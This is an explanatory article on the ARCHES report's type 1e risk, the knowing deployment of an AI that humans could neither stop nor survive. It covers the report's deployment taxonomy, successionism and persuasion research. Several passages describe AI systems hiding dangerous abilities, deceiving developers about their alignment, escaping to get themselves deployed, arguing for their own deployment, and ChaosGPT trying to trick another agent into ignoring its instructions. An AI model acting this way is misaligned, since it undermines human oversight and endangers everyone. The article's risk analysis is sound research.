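# Voluntary deployment of misaligned prepotent AI: risk type 1e in the ARCHES report

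## What is a misaligned prepotent AI?

Voluntary deployment of misaligned prepotent AI is a category of risk to human survival in which developers deploy an AI system knowing that humanity could neither stop it nor survive its effects. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines the category and labels it type 1e, the last of five ways such a system might come into use. The report uses "prepotent" as its own technical term for an AI whose effects on the Earth would be both enormous and unstoppable. It also uses "misaligned" in a much narrower sense than most writers on AI do.

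### Origin and purpose

Andrew Critch and David Krueger dated the report June 11, 2020. Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. They wrote it for AI researchers who already had some interest in preventing human extinction, and did not aim to persuade readers that extinction is likely. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction from AI explicitly and at length. They thought this was partly because computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do, and partly because science fiction had covered the subject first and put some academics off it. Most of the report describes twenty-nine research directions and notes how each might backfire.

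Critch and Krueger measure harm by extinction, rather than by global catastrophe in general, because extinction is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. A wider measure would have required them to argue first about what counts as a catastrophe. Even extinction is not precisely defined, since they leave open, for instance, whether humanity would be extinct if digital copies of human minds carried on after the last biological human had died.

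Critch and Krueger also argue that if extinction comes within a century, people will probably have caused it. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. If an event has happened s times in n trials, Laplace's law of succession gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next one. With no extinctions in 100 centuries, the chance of natural extinction in the next century is 1/102, or just under 1%. They call this use of the rule naive, and it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, but it is a reason to look for the danger in human activity. Besides AI, the human-caused risks they list are engineered pandemics, climate change and nuclear winter.

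### Prepotence

An AI system, for the purposes of ARCHES, is any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units need not cooperate, and no single group need have built them. Such a system is prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- Its effects on the world would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, the agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
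- No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse those effects, even if every member of the group suddenly agreed to try.

An AI system would still be prepotent if people could push the transformation in a better direction but could not halt it. The first condition on its own roughly matches what the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy has called transformative AI. A technology that changed the economy as much as steam power did would be transformative but not prepotent if people could still switch it off.

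The definition depends on what a system would do if deployed, so a system can be prepotent while it is still on an isolated computer in a laboratory. Critch and Krueger do not dwell on this implication, but type 1e depends on it, since developers can only make a knowing decision about a system before it has had its effects.

Critch and Krueger think people could probably build a prepotent AI, because evolution had no reason to make humans as good at controlling an environment as physics allows. They then describe three capabilities, any one of which might be enough to make an AI prepotent.

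Technological autonomy is the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industrialists at original research and engineering. A system with that ability might build other systems that are prepotent. It might also become prepotent itself by extending its scientific work in the physical world until people could no longer contend with it, much as other animals cannot contend with human industry.

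Replication speed is an AI's ability to copy itself and use up physical resources faster than civilisation can respond. An AI with this ability would be like a virus, which can kill a large animal as a by-product of taking its cells apart for materials. The virus only has to solve one specific problem, getting past the immune system, and it can do this without being cleverer than the animal in any ordinary sense.

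Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations, suddenly or gradually, into handing over control of their resources. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as a precedent, since one man's speeches and writings did much to bring it about in a time of political unrest. The example is good evidence that language alone can do vast damage, but weaker evidence for the second condition, because a coalition of states eventually defeated Nazi Germany.

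A prepotent AI need not be superintelligent, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as being much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, and Critch and Krueger do not dispute this. But they consider the concept stricter than necessary, because a system could lack general wisdom and social skill and still replicate too fast for anyone to contain. To them, Bostrom's argument also seems to assume that the system behaves roughly like a rational agent pursuing goals, an assumption they prefer to avoid. The virus example is the main support for the claim that prepotence doesn't require superintelligence, since a system with technological autonomy, as they define it, would already be superhuman across science and engineering.

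### "Misaligned" means unsurvivable

AI alignment ordinarily means getting a system to behave in accordance with someone's values, whether those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that standard, a chatbot that flatters its users is somewhat misaligned. Critch and Krueger needed a sharp line between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned" for prepotent systems, so they define a prepotent AI as misaligned if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. They abbreviate misaligned prepotent AI to MPAI and treat "unsurvivable AI" as an equivalent term. Any unsurvivable system is also prepotent, since people who could stop or undo its effects could survive them.

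The definition excludes many outcomes that most people would dread. For example, a prepotent system that kept a few million people alive in permanent captivity would not be an MPAI. Critch and Krueger exclude such futures deliberately, partly to avoid arguing about which futures are bad enough to count, and partly because "existential" does not naturally suggest a world with survivors. They also exclude weapons that humans might develop with an AI's help, such as a new pathogen. In that case, the weapon would be the threat to survival, and people would be using it.

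The definition also excludes an AI that leads humanity to an extinction people could have prevented at every step but never did. Because the planet stays habitable throughout, such an AI is "extinctive" but not unsurvivable. Critch and Krueger leave open what "bring about" means in the definition. For example, if one system builds a second, and the second makes the Earth uninhabitable, they don't say whether the first brought about that result. They note that any scientific claim that a system is safe in this sense would have to settle the question.

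### Deployment events

An MPAI deployment event happens when someone deploys an MPAI or when an AI already in use becomes one. Critch and Krueger count the second case because the loss of control from then on may be much the same. They define transformative and prepotent deployment events the same way, and because the three categories nest, the events can only come in one order. Once a transformative AI is in use, a huge change to the human habitat follows, but people may still be able to reverse it. After a prepotent deployment event they cannot reverse it, though they may be able to channel it. After an MPAI deployment event they can no longer prevent extinction.

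All three could happen at once or years apart. Extinction might also come long after the last of them, so people might not notice when it becomes unavoidable. The decision to release a system is therefore not the only one that matters. A system that was harmless at launch might pass the threshold later, because the system changes or because humanity becomes less able to withstand it.

Critch and Krueger call MPAI deployment events Tier 1 and divide them into five types according to who built the system, what the builders knew and whether they consented. Tier 2 consists of social conditions, such as a race between rival developers, that make Tier 1 events more likely.

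### The Human Fragility Argument

The definitions so far don't imply that a prepotent AI is deadly. People might survive some prepotent systems, or even benefit greatly from them. Critch and Krueger give a reason to expect otherwise, which they call the Human Fragility Argument.

1. Humans need a narrow set of physical conditions, including oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, tolerable temperature, pressure and radiation, and air and water free of many poisons. Machines already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars.
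2. Most possible states of the Earth fall outside that narrow set.
3. A prepotent AI by definition changes the Earth on a global scale, in ways that people cannot halt. Many such changes, if they went on compounding, would eventually take away something that people need.
4. A prepotent AI that nobody has made any effort to render safe is therefore likely to end in a world that humans cannot survive.

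The third step does not depend on any particular disaster. Each path to an uninhabitable Earth may be improbable while the chance that at least one occurs is high. For example (this one is not from ARCHES), if there were a hundred independent paths, each with a 1% chance, the probability that at least one occurs would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That figure depends heavily on the paths being independent. If engineers gave a system one constraint that reliably kept humans alive, it would block most of the hundred paths at once, and if the constraint failed, most of them might open at once.

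The argument also concerns an "arbitrarily generated" system, which Critch and Krueger compare to an arbitrarily generated planet, where nobody would expect to be able to breathe. Developers do not choose AI systems arbitrarily, however. They train them on human writing, test them and discard the ones that behave badly. The real disagreement is about how much this improves humanity's odds of survival. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds can change. In their account, humanity is more likely to survive the more coordinated effort it puts into safety.

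ARCHES does not say how much effort would be enough. Doing so would take a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity as a whole safe, and no such theory exists. The report cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that a complex system whose parts depend tightly on one another will eventually fail catastrophically. But it also cites studies of highly reliable organisations, which suggest that people can run hazardous systems for decades without an incident. Decades of safety are not very reassuring here, because a prepotent AI would have to stay safe indefinitely and no one could shut it down after the first serious mistake.

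The argument still supports the claim that a prepotent AI would probably be fatal by default, meaning without safety work. The probability is unknown if safety work is done. Developers in a type 1e case already know that their system is unsurvivable, so they do not need the argument to establish that. It is relevant to type 1e because it implies that people could cause extinction without wanting to.

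### Could humanity simply avoid prepotence?

The obvious way to avoid the dangers of prepotent AI is never to build it. Critch and Krueger ask, "why not build highly beneficial non-prepotent AI instead?" They regard prepotence as an unnecessary risk from many perspectives, but they don't pursue the question further.

One objection is that the alternative may not be workable. The capabilities that would make an AI prepotent overlap with those that people most want from it. An AI that outperformed the world's scientists could cure diseases, but it would also meet the definition of technological autonomy. There is also no agreed test for when a system has become prepotent, and it might become so after release. Restraint would also have to be nearly universal. Critch and Krueger expect that soon after anyone learns to direct a powerful AI effectively, outsiders will seek a share of control, its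 creators will have reasons to sell copies, and other laboratories will try to reproduce it. They also describe how automated companies that are not prepotent individually might together form a prepotent economy.

Competition already shapes how at least one safety-minded developer reasons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He argues that a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. Amodei is not defending prepotent AI, but a developer who accepts his argument has a continuing reason not to be the first to stop.

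Historical examples give some support to both sides. Critch and Krueger point out that governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their counterexamples are the First World War, in which commanders had machine guns and mustard gas before they had worked out tactics to match, and the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, a consequence of competing firms' trading algorithms. The ozone problem was probably easier, since a regulator can identify a banned chemical far more readily than a dangerous level of capability. Still, the objection shows only that abstaining would be hard, not that people could survive a prepotent AI.

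### The systems of 2026

In 2020 Critch and Krueger stated flatly that the AI then in use posed no existential risk, because it was too limited in what it could do and in where people applied it. Developers now argue the point at length. In a long section on misalignment in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that the expected harm from *known* misalignment is low. Anthropic uses "misalignment" in the ordinary, wider sense. A company can thus knowingly deploy a somewhat misaligned model without coming near type 1e, provided the model is not prepotent.

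Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, checked that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, they questioned the methodology of Anthropic's report but affirmed that the risk was low. They called their review "relatively lightweight". It drew only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

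Extinction is a kind of catastrophe, so if the risk of catastrophe is low, the risk of extinction is at least as low. To that extent, the 2020 judgement still holds for one company's models, though it has changed from "none" to "low". The 2020 judgement rested on what the systems of the day could not do, so its support weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a November assessment with much fuller access to the company's data, again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Automating AI research is much easier than outdoing all the world's scientists and engineers, but it is a step towards technological autonomy.

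## When is a deployment voluntary, and how do the other four types differ?

Critch and Krueger sort MPAI deployment events by asking about the people who built the system, because they were writing for AI developers. Their decision tree has four questions, and whoever applies it stops at the first "yes".

1. Did no single team have primary responsibility for developing the technology? If so, the event is type 1a.
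2. Did the team fail to recognise, before the technology was both in use and prepotent, that it was or would become prepotent? If so, the event is type 1b.
3. Did the team fail to recognise, before the technology was both in use and misaligned, that it was or would become misaligned? If so, the event is type 1c.
4. Did the event happen without the team's voluntary permission? If so, the event is type 1d.

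A deployment is type 1e if the answer to all four questions is "no." This means that a single team was responsible, knew that people could neither stop the system nor survive it, and let the deployment happen. Every MPAI deployment event therefore falls under one of the five types. But because 1e is defined only by elimination, any vagueness in the four questions makes 1e vague too.

"Voluntary" means only that the team gave permission. The team does not have to want anyone to die and, as the tree is worded, does not have to launch the system itself. A team that sold an MPAI to a customer, knowing what would happen when the customer switched it on, would have permitted the deployment. A team can also give permission after launch, by leaving a system running when it foresees that the system will become unsurvivable. ARCHES gives no example of this, but its definitions allow it to count as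 type 1e.

| Type | Test | Example in ARCHES | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: uncoordinated development | No single team was primarily responsible | Group A's system, which manages an online machine-learning service, gains a missing ability from an algorithm that Group B published | Respected assessments of what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination |
| 1b: unrecognised prepotence | The team did not see that people would be unable to stop the system | Developers pay too little attention after launch to notice their system becoming prepotent | A rigorous theory for recognising prepotence, even when a system's behaviour conceals its abilities |
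| 1c: unrecognised misalignment | The team did not see that people would be unable to survive the system | Developers build a prepotent system to improve the world permanently, and overestimate its alignment | A rigorous discipline for aligning powerful systems and detecting misalignment |
| 1d: involuntary deployment | The team did not permit the event | Hackers obtain a system that its developers were studying because they suspected it was dangerous | Measures that help well-meaning developers to foresee and prevent harmful uses of their inventions |
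| 1e: voluntary deployment | None of the above applies | A group pursues values that make extinction an inevitable side effect | Measures to keep misguided people from developing and deploying powerful AI |

### What the first four types cover

People can contribute to a type 1a event knowingly. In the example of Groups A and B, some members of each group may realise that their work could add up to an MPAI, and continue because their own incentives favour it. Critch and Krueger compare them to countries that keep emitting carbon despite the combined danger. Many knowing contributions are therefore not classed as type 1e, because the tree sorts cases by responsibility before knowledge.

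Type 1b has two versions. A system may become prepotent after launch, while its developers lack information about what it is doing, ignore that information or misinterpret it. Or it may be prepotent from the start, and the developers never check or check badly. In both cases, they designed their safety measures for a weaker system, so the released system is relatively likely to be unsurvivable as well as prepotent.

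Dangerous abilities are hardest to recognise when a system's behaviour conceals them. This could happen without the system planning it, if developers kept discarding versions that looked dangerous until they were left with one that hid its dangerous abilities. A system capable of social reasoning might also learn to evade the checks. The same problem arises in type 1c, where a system might deceive people into thinking it was aligned.

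The remedies for both types are scientific, but people can also misjudge good evidence. According to *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a later post by Critch, a 2018 draft of ARCHES included an overview of biases likely to impair AI risk assessments. A prospective co-author asked Critch to remove the overview, worried that AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science.

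Critch and Krueger divide type 1d into releases, in which an existing MPAI gets out, and conversions, in which a system already in use becomes one. A release might be a simple accident, comparable to a nuclear meltdown. Hackers might steal the code, or a military or terrorist group might seize it by force, perhaps without knowing what it does. A running copy of the system might also develop the goal of being deployed and escape. A conversion can happen if the developers fail to control how others interact with the system after launch, or if an outside event such as a war leaves humanity more vulnerable to it.

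### Five versions of the same factories

To see how the types differ, suppose an AI system runs factories that mine their own ore, generate their own power and build more factories. Once there are enough of them, people can no longer shut them down, and the fumes build up until nobody can breathe the air.

- **1a.** One company sells the software that plans and builds the factories. The software cannot make computer chips, so the factories still depend on human suppliers. Then an unrelated laboratory publishes an automated method of making chips, the software adopts it, and the factories no longer need anyone.
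- **1b.** A single company builds the whole system. Its engineers believe they can stop the factories by disconnecting them from the electricity grid, and they overlook the generators that the factories will build.
- **1c.** The engineers know about the generators and accept that the expansion will be unstoppable. They think people will survive it, because they have set a strict limit on the fumes from each factory. They have set no limit on the number of factories.
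- **1d.** The engineers notice that mistake as well, and lock the software away on an isolated computer. A thief copies it and starts the first factory.
- **1e.** There is no thief. The engineers know that the factories will be unstoppable and that everyone will die, and the company starts the first factory itself.

The air becomes equally unbreathable in all five cases. Someone who inspected only the finished software could not tell the last four apart, because they differ in what the engineers believed and what they allowed. Better science would help in 1b and 1c, where engineers who understood the generators and the fumes would presumably stop, but in 1e they already understand both. Critch and Krueger therefore present type 1e as a danger that could remain even if most of the field could easily align powerful systems and kept existing ones out of the wrong hands.

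### A war between AI systems

The classification can also depend on what one participant in a conflict knew. In Direction 15, which proposes research on relationships between AI systems, Critch and Krueger imagine a war between AI systems that leaves the Earth uninhabitable. If rival teams at war with each other built the systems, the systems together count as the MPAI. The event is then type 1a, or type 1e if one team recognised that its own involvement would make the war unsurvivable. If the developers did not expect or intend the war, or its intensity, the event could instead be type 1b, 1c or 1d.

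It is hard to reach 1e by following the tree. Several teams built the warring systems, so it seems no single team was responsible and the sorting should stop at 1a. Perhaps the team that knew counts as primarily responsible, since it alone understood that joining in would turn a survivable war into a fatal one. But then responsibility depends on knowledge, which the tree treats as a separate question. This solution also fails if two teams knew.

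An event is not type 1e just because people expected it. In a related example, humanity loses power to a coalition of AI systems. Everyone expected the coalition, but human institutions failed to work together to stop it. ARCHES classes this as 1a or 1d, presumably because no team gave the coalition permission.

### Cases that strain the definition

Some other cases are awkward to classify if the tree's wording is applied strictly. Critch and Krueger do not raise the difficulties below.

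One of the three examples of type 1e in ARCHES may not belong there. Under the heading "malice", a military or terrorist organisation develops an MPAI in the misguided hope of controlling it to threaten its adversaries. If the group thinks it could stop the system, it has failed to recognise that the system is prepotent, which makes the case 1b. If it knows it could not stop the system but expects to direct the damage at its enemies, it has failed to recognise that the system is misaligned, which makes the case 1c. The example is clearly 1e only if the group understands that the system would kill everyone, including its own members, hopes to control whether anyone deploys it, and eventually deploys it. Using an MPAI as a doomsday device in this way is much rarer than ordinary military overconfidence.

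The tree also uses yes-or-no questions, while real developers would answer them with probabilities. Suppose a team thinks there is a 60% chance that its system is prepotent and, if it is, a 20% chance that it is unsurvivable. By launching, the team accepts a 12% chance of extinction. If recognising something means thinking it more likely than not, the team has recognised the prepotence but not the misalignment, and any disaster would be type 1c. If suspicion is enough, it would be 1e. The examples in ARCHES suggest that suspicion is enough, since the developers in type 1c "realize or suspect" that their system is prepotent, and those in type 1d only suspect that theirs is an MPAI. With a low threshold, 1e would include any disaster whose developers had knowingly run a modest risk of it, while a threshold near certainty would leave the category almost empty.

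Type 1b in Critch and Krueger's report includes developers who never tried to assess whether their system was prepotent. A company that skipped the test because it feared the result would therefore fall in the same category as one that tested carefully and got the wrong answer.

Theft is hard to classify because the tree sorts deployments only by facts about the developers. If a thief launches an MPAI knowing exactly what it will do, the deployment is still type 1d because the developers did not permit it. But if the thief steals a system that is not yet prepotent and finishes developing it into an MPAI, the thief is arguably its developer, which would make the launch type 1e. Critch and Krueger come close to this point when they note that some measures against type 1e would also guard against unauthorised access to "near-prepotent systems or code bases".

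### Does internal use count as deployment?

The meaning of "deployed" is unclear. Critch and Krueger define a deployment event but assume the ordinary meaning of deployment. Their examples imply that running a system is not the same as deploying it, because type 1d includes a running copy that finds a way to get itself deployed. They do not say how to classify a system that does real work only inside the company that built it.

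In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, which they define as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems this way first, because a company might gain more by automating its own AI research than by selling access, and can keep the system from its competitors. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues add that an internal system could have weaker safeguards and much more access than a public one, perhaps including permission to change its own trained parameters or those of its successors. They concede that there is little public evidence about what companies allow.

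The law does not settle the meaning of "deploy" either. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines the word more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal reference site. The law names internal use separately in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a company must explain its precautions before using such a model extensively in-house, and must address the risk that the model will circumvent internal oversight.

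The broader meaning of "deployment" makes more sense for type 1e, because a system with enough access can transform the world even if all its users are employees. Under the narrow meaning, a company could knowingly put an MPAI in charge of its own laboratories and factories, and this would not count as deployment.

Companies now face a milder version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills's sources said that the strongest models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills does not describe these models as prepotent, and writes that they have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually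 every field.

### How Critch later redrew the category

Critch has since co-written two more taxonomies, and both divide up the cases that ARCHES puts in type 1e. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) widens the subject from extinction to any society-scale harm. It follows the fault trees that safety engineers use, which start from an outcome to avoid and branch until they cover every way of reaching it. In a post also titled *TASRA*, Critch (2023) hoped that the paper would persuade more people to look for risks with exhaustive arguments of this kind. Critch and Russell concede that an exhaustive tree isn't necessarily useful, since dividing cases by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive.

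Like ARCHES, TASRA first sets aside harms for which no unified group is primarily accountable. It then sorts the rest by whether the creators expected a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk to society, and whether they intended the AI to harm anyone. Creators who anticipated the risk but intended no harm fall under "willful indifference". Those who intended harm fall under criminal weaponization, or state weaponization if they were acting for a government.

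Asking about a substantial risk avoids much of the trouble with probabilities. The team that accepted a 12% chance of extinction would no longer fall outside the category just because it thought survival more likely. "Substantial" is vague, but people can argue about where the threshold should be. Asking about intent also resolves most versions of the malice example, because a group that builds an AI to attack its enemies is weaponizing it whether or not it expects to stay in control.

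The split also allows a different remedy for each motive. Critch and Russell illustrate willful indifference with a company that discovers through automated testing that it can gain users by getting them to cause problems for one another. Some employees object and one arranges an outside audit, but the system is too opaque for the auditors to prove anything, and the company carries on. As remedies, Critch and Russell suggest industry norms, continual examination of companies' effects on people, and AI whose decisions people can interpret. Against criminals, they propose cryptographic methods that would stop people from taking a program apart to remove its safeguards. Against war between states, they propose AI tools for mediation and for sharing control of powerful systems.

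TASRA has no separate type for involuntary deployment and classifies accidental leaks as impacts that are "bigger than expected". Theft is still hard to classify, because the decision tree sorts risks by what an AI's creators intended, but the discussion of criminal weaponization is partly about people who repurpose technology that others built for harmless ends.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) now organises the tree around intent instead of developers. It classifies omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by whether there was an intent to kill and, if so, whether states, institutions, individuals or an AI itself held it. The thief's intent therefore counts no matter who built the system, and the classification doesn't depend on what "deployed" means. The taxonomy also covers AI-assisted weapons such as engineered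 pathogens, which ARCHES leaves out.

Omnicide can be intentional even if nobody meant to kill everyone, as long as someone meant to kill some people. Critch and Tsimerman base this on the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which bystanders killed during an intentional murder count as murder victims too. A group that used an AI to kill its enemies and wiped out humanity by mistake would therefore have committed intentional omnicide, whether or not it believed it could control the system. The case would be less clear if the group meant only to threaten its enemies. In the paper's scenario of intentional omnicide by states, automated drone fleets respond to each border violation with a deeper one until the war kills almost everyone. ARCHES would probably classify that war as type 1a.

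The 2025 taxonomy, however, classifies an omnicide by whether anyone has killing as a goal, not by what anyone knew. In its scenario of unintentional omnicide, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland because agriculture is less profitable, and most of the remaining people starve. Many people accept this as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress, but nobody is trying to kill them. By that standard, the company in the last version of the factory example commits unintentional omnicide if it wants only the factories' output, and so does the company whose engineers overlooked the generators. ARCHES and TASRA would each put the two companies in different categories.

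## Why would anyone knowingly deploy such a system?

Anyone who released an unsurvivable AI would normally expect to die along with everybody else, so doing it knowingly requires an unusual motive. Critch and Krueger give three examples, in a sentence or two each, which they label indifference, malice and confusion. Elsewhere in ARCHES, they describe a group deploying its system in desperation during a race. Developers might also accept a *chance* of disaster while hoping to avoid it, which is much easier to imagine but usually does not count as type 1e.

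### Indifference

People who do not care whether the human species survives might deploy a powerful AI for an ordinary goal such as making money, even though extinction would be an inevitable side effect. Extinction might come decades after people lost the power to prevent it, so an elderly owner could enjoy the profits and die of natural causes first.

The goal could also be a moral one. Some people in AI think it would be acceptable, or even good, for machines to take humanity's place, a view called successionism. The most eminent person to argue along these lines is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton made the case in four steps:

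1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable, and encourages people to think positively about it. He also says that some possible outcomes are bad, and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. Even if all four steps of his argument are right, they imply only that unaugmented humans will lose power, not that humans will die out.

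Sutton has discussed extinction more directly elsewhere. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying, "Biological extinction, that's not the point," because human understanding and consciousness could continue without biological humans. In a 2015 talk, he asked whether, if AI did kill everyone, it would be so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. But Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 event where Sutton imagined people and AI systems cooperating peacefully despite having different goals, and said he wanted to avoid dominance. Together, these statements suggest that Sutton hopes for coexistence but does not regard the survival of biological humans as essential.

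Welcoming a successor is very different from deploying an MPAI. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised a symposium in September 2025 on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. But most unsurvivable systems would not be worthy successors. The factories in the earlier example would leave behind poisonous air and more factories, and a successionist has as much reason as anyone else to prevent that. The narrower, worrying case is a developer who believes that a system would kill everyone and also be a worthy successor. The first belief would stop most people from deploying it, but it might not stop some successionists.

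Few people seem to hold such views. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reports that Faggella told a speaker who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only audience in the country that would mostly disagree. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore reports that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier also thinks believers are few, but that they hold very influential positions. Landymore also notes that Sutton does not run a big technology company or design its models.

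Successionists could affect the risk without deploying anything. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton argued against centralised control based on fear and in favour of decentralised cooperation. Critch and Krueger's proposed remedy for type 1e is to keep misguided people from building and deploying powerful AI, which is hard to do without some sort of control.

### Malice

ARCHES describes a malicious group, a military or terrorist organisation, that hopes to threaten its adversaries with an MPAI. This example clearly belongs to type 1e only if the group knows that the system would kill its own members too. The threat works only if the adversaries believe that the group might carry it out, so the group has a reason to make a launch look likely, perhaps by setting the system to launch automatically if someone attacks. A more convincing arrangement would also make it easier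 for a false alarm to kill everyone.

In April 2023, a user of Auto-GPT told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*. Auto-GPT is an open-source program that lets a language model plan and carry out tasks. The user named the system ChaosGPT and set it to run until it succeeded. It searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then tried to recruit a second AI agent to help with the research. The agent replied that it was focused only on peace, and ChaosGPT tried unsuccessfully to trick it into ignoring its instructions. By the time Vice published its article, ChaosGPT had produced only two tweets, on an account with 19 followers.

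The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* cited the episode as an example of the serious risk from individual bad actors, while noting that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons. The episode is good evidence that someone will type in such an instruction almost as soon as the software exists. But the user may have been joking, and could be fairly sure that a chatbot with a search engine would not succeed, so it is weak evidence that the same person would give the instruction if it might work.

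ChaosGPT also differs from the malice example in ARCHES because its user's stated target was humanity, not a particular adversary. Someone who sincerely wanted to destroy humanity would fit type 1e better than a group hoping to use an MPAI against its enemies, because that person would not have to be mistaken about what the system would do.

### Confusion

In the third example, developers who would not normally ignore or threaten human welfare become convinced by "morally confusing arguments" that they should deploy an MPAI. Their mistake must be about values. They still believe that everyone will die, but they have been persuaded that this does not matter or that something else matters more. If they had instead been persuaded that the system was safe, they would have failed to recognise its misalignment, and the case would be type 1c. Calling this "confusion" assumes that the argument is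 bad, which a committed successionist would dispute.

Critch and Krueger suggest that the arguments for deploying an MPAI might come from indifferent or malicious people. By their labels, a successionist who deployed one would be indifferent, and an ordinary engineer persuaded by the successionist to do so would be confused. An October 2025 essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, examines why successionist ideas might spread whether or not they are true.

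An AI could also argue for its own deployment. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a system whose goals are easier to achieve once it is in use has an incentive to get itself deployed. It might therefore appeal to its developers' concerns about how they ought to treat it, whether or not those concerns were justified, though Carlsmith expects that some would be. Developers would then have to tell good moral arguments from self-serving ones and could not ignore them all.

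There is good evidence that AI can change people's opinions on ordinary political questions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue before and after talking with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model without extra training in persuasion, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted opinion by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

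Models were most persuasive when they were told to provide facts and evidence. Telling them to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values, worked less well than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This kind of persuasion seems more relevant to type 1c, where a model might convince developers of something false about its safety, than to type 1e, where developers already know the facts that matter most.

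*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested moral judgements directly in a smaller experiment. Participants judged two standard dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, then read an AI's counterarguments. About 32% reversed their judgement in one dilemma and 37% in the other. No group received similar counterarguments from a human, so it isn't clear how much the reversals depended on the counterarguments coming from an AI.

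Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same is true of developers, an AI might have more success with those who already lean towards successionism.

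These persuasion experiments differ greatly from the type 1e scenario. The participants were members of the public answering paid surveys, and the most any of them did was sign a petition or give away a little money. A development team would be deciding whether to kill everyone they knew, probably over weeks or months and with colleagues who disagreed. However, the models in the 2025 experiments are now well out of date, and no one has measured how persuasive a prepotent system would be.

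### Desperation in a race

Critch and Krueger describe a race in which two teams compete to build powerful AI, and each takes risks that society as a whole would consider irresponsible. Most of the danger comes from haste, because teams that neglect safety and security are more likely to cause one of the first four types of disaster. But if one competitor is a military or terrorist organisation, it might deploy its system "in a desperate attempt to overthrow their competitors by force", which Critch and Krueger classify as type 1e.

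ARCHES does not explain why an organisation in a conflict would deploy such a system if it knew that its own side would die. Its leaders might think defeat would be no better than death, or they might expect their rival to launch something just as deadly, in which case holding back would save nobody.

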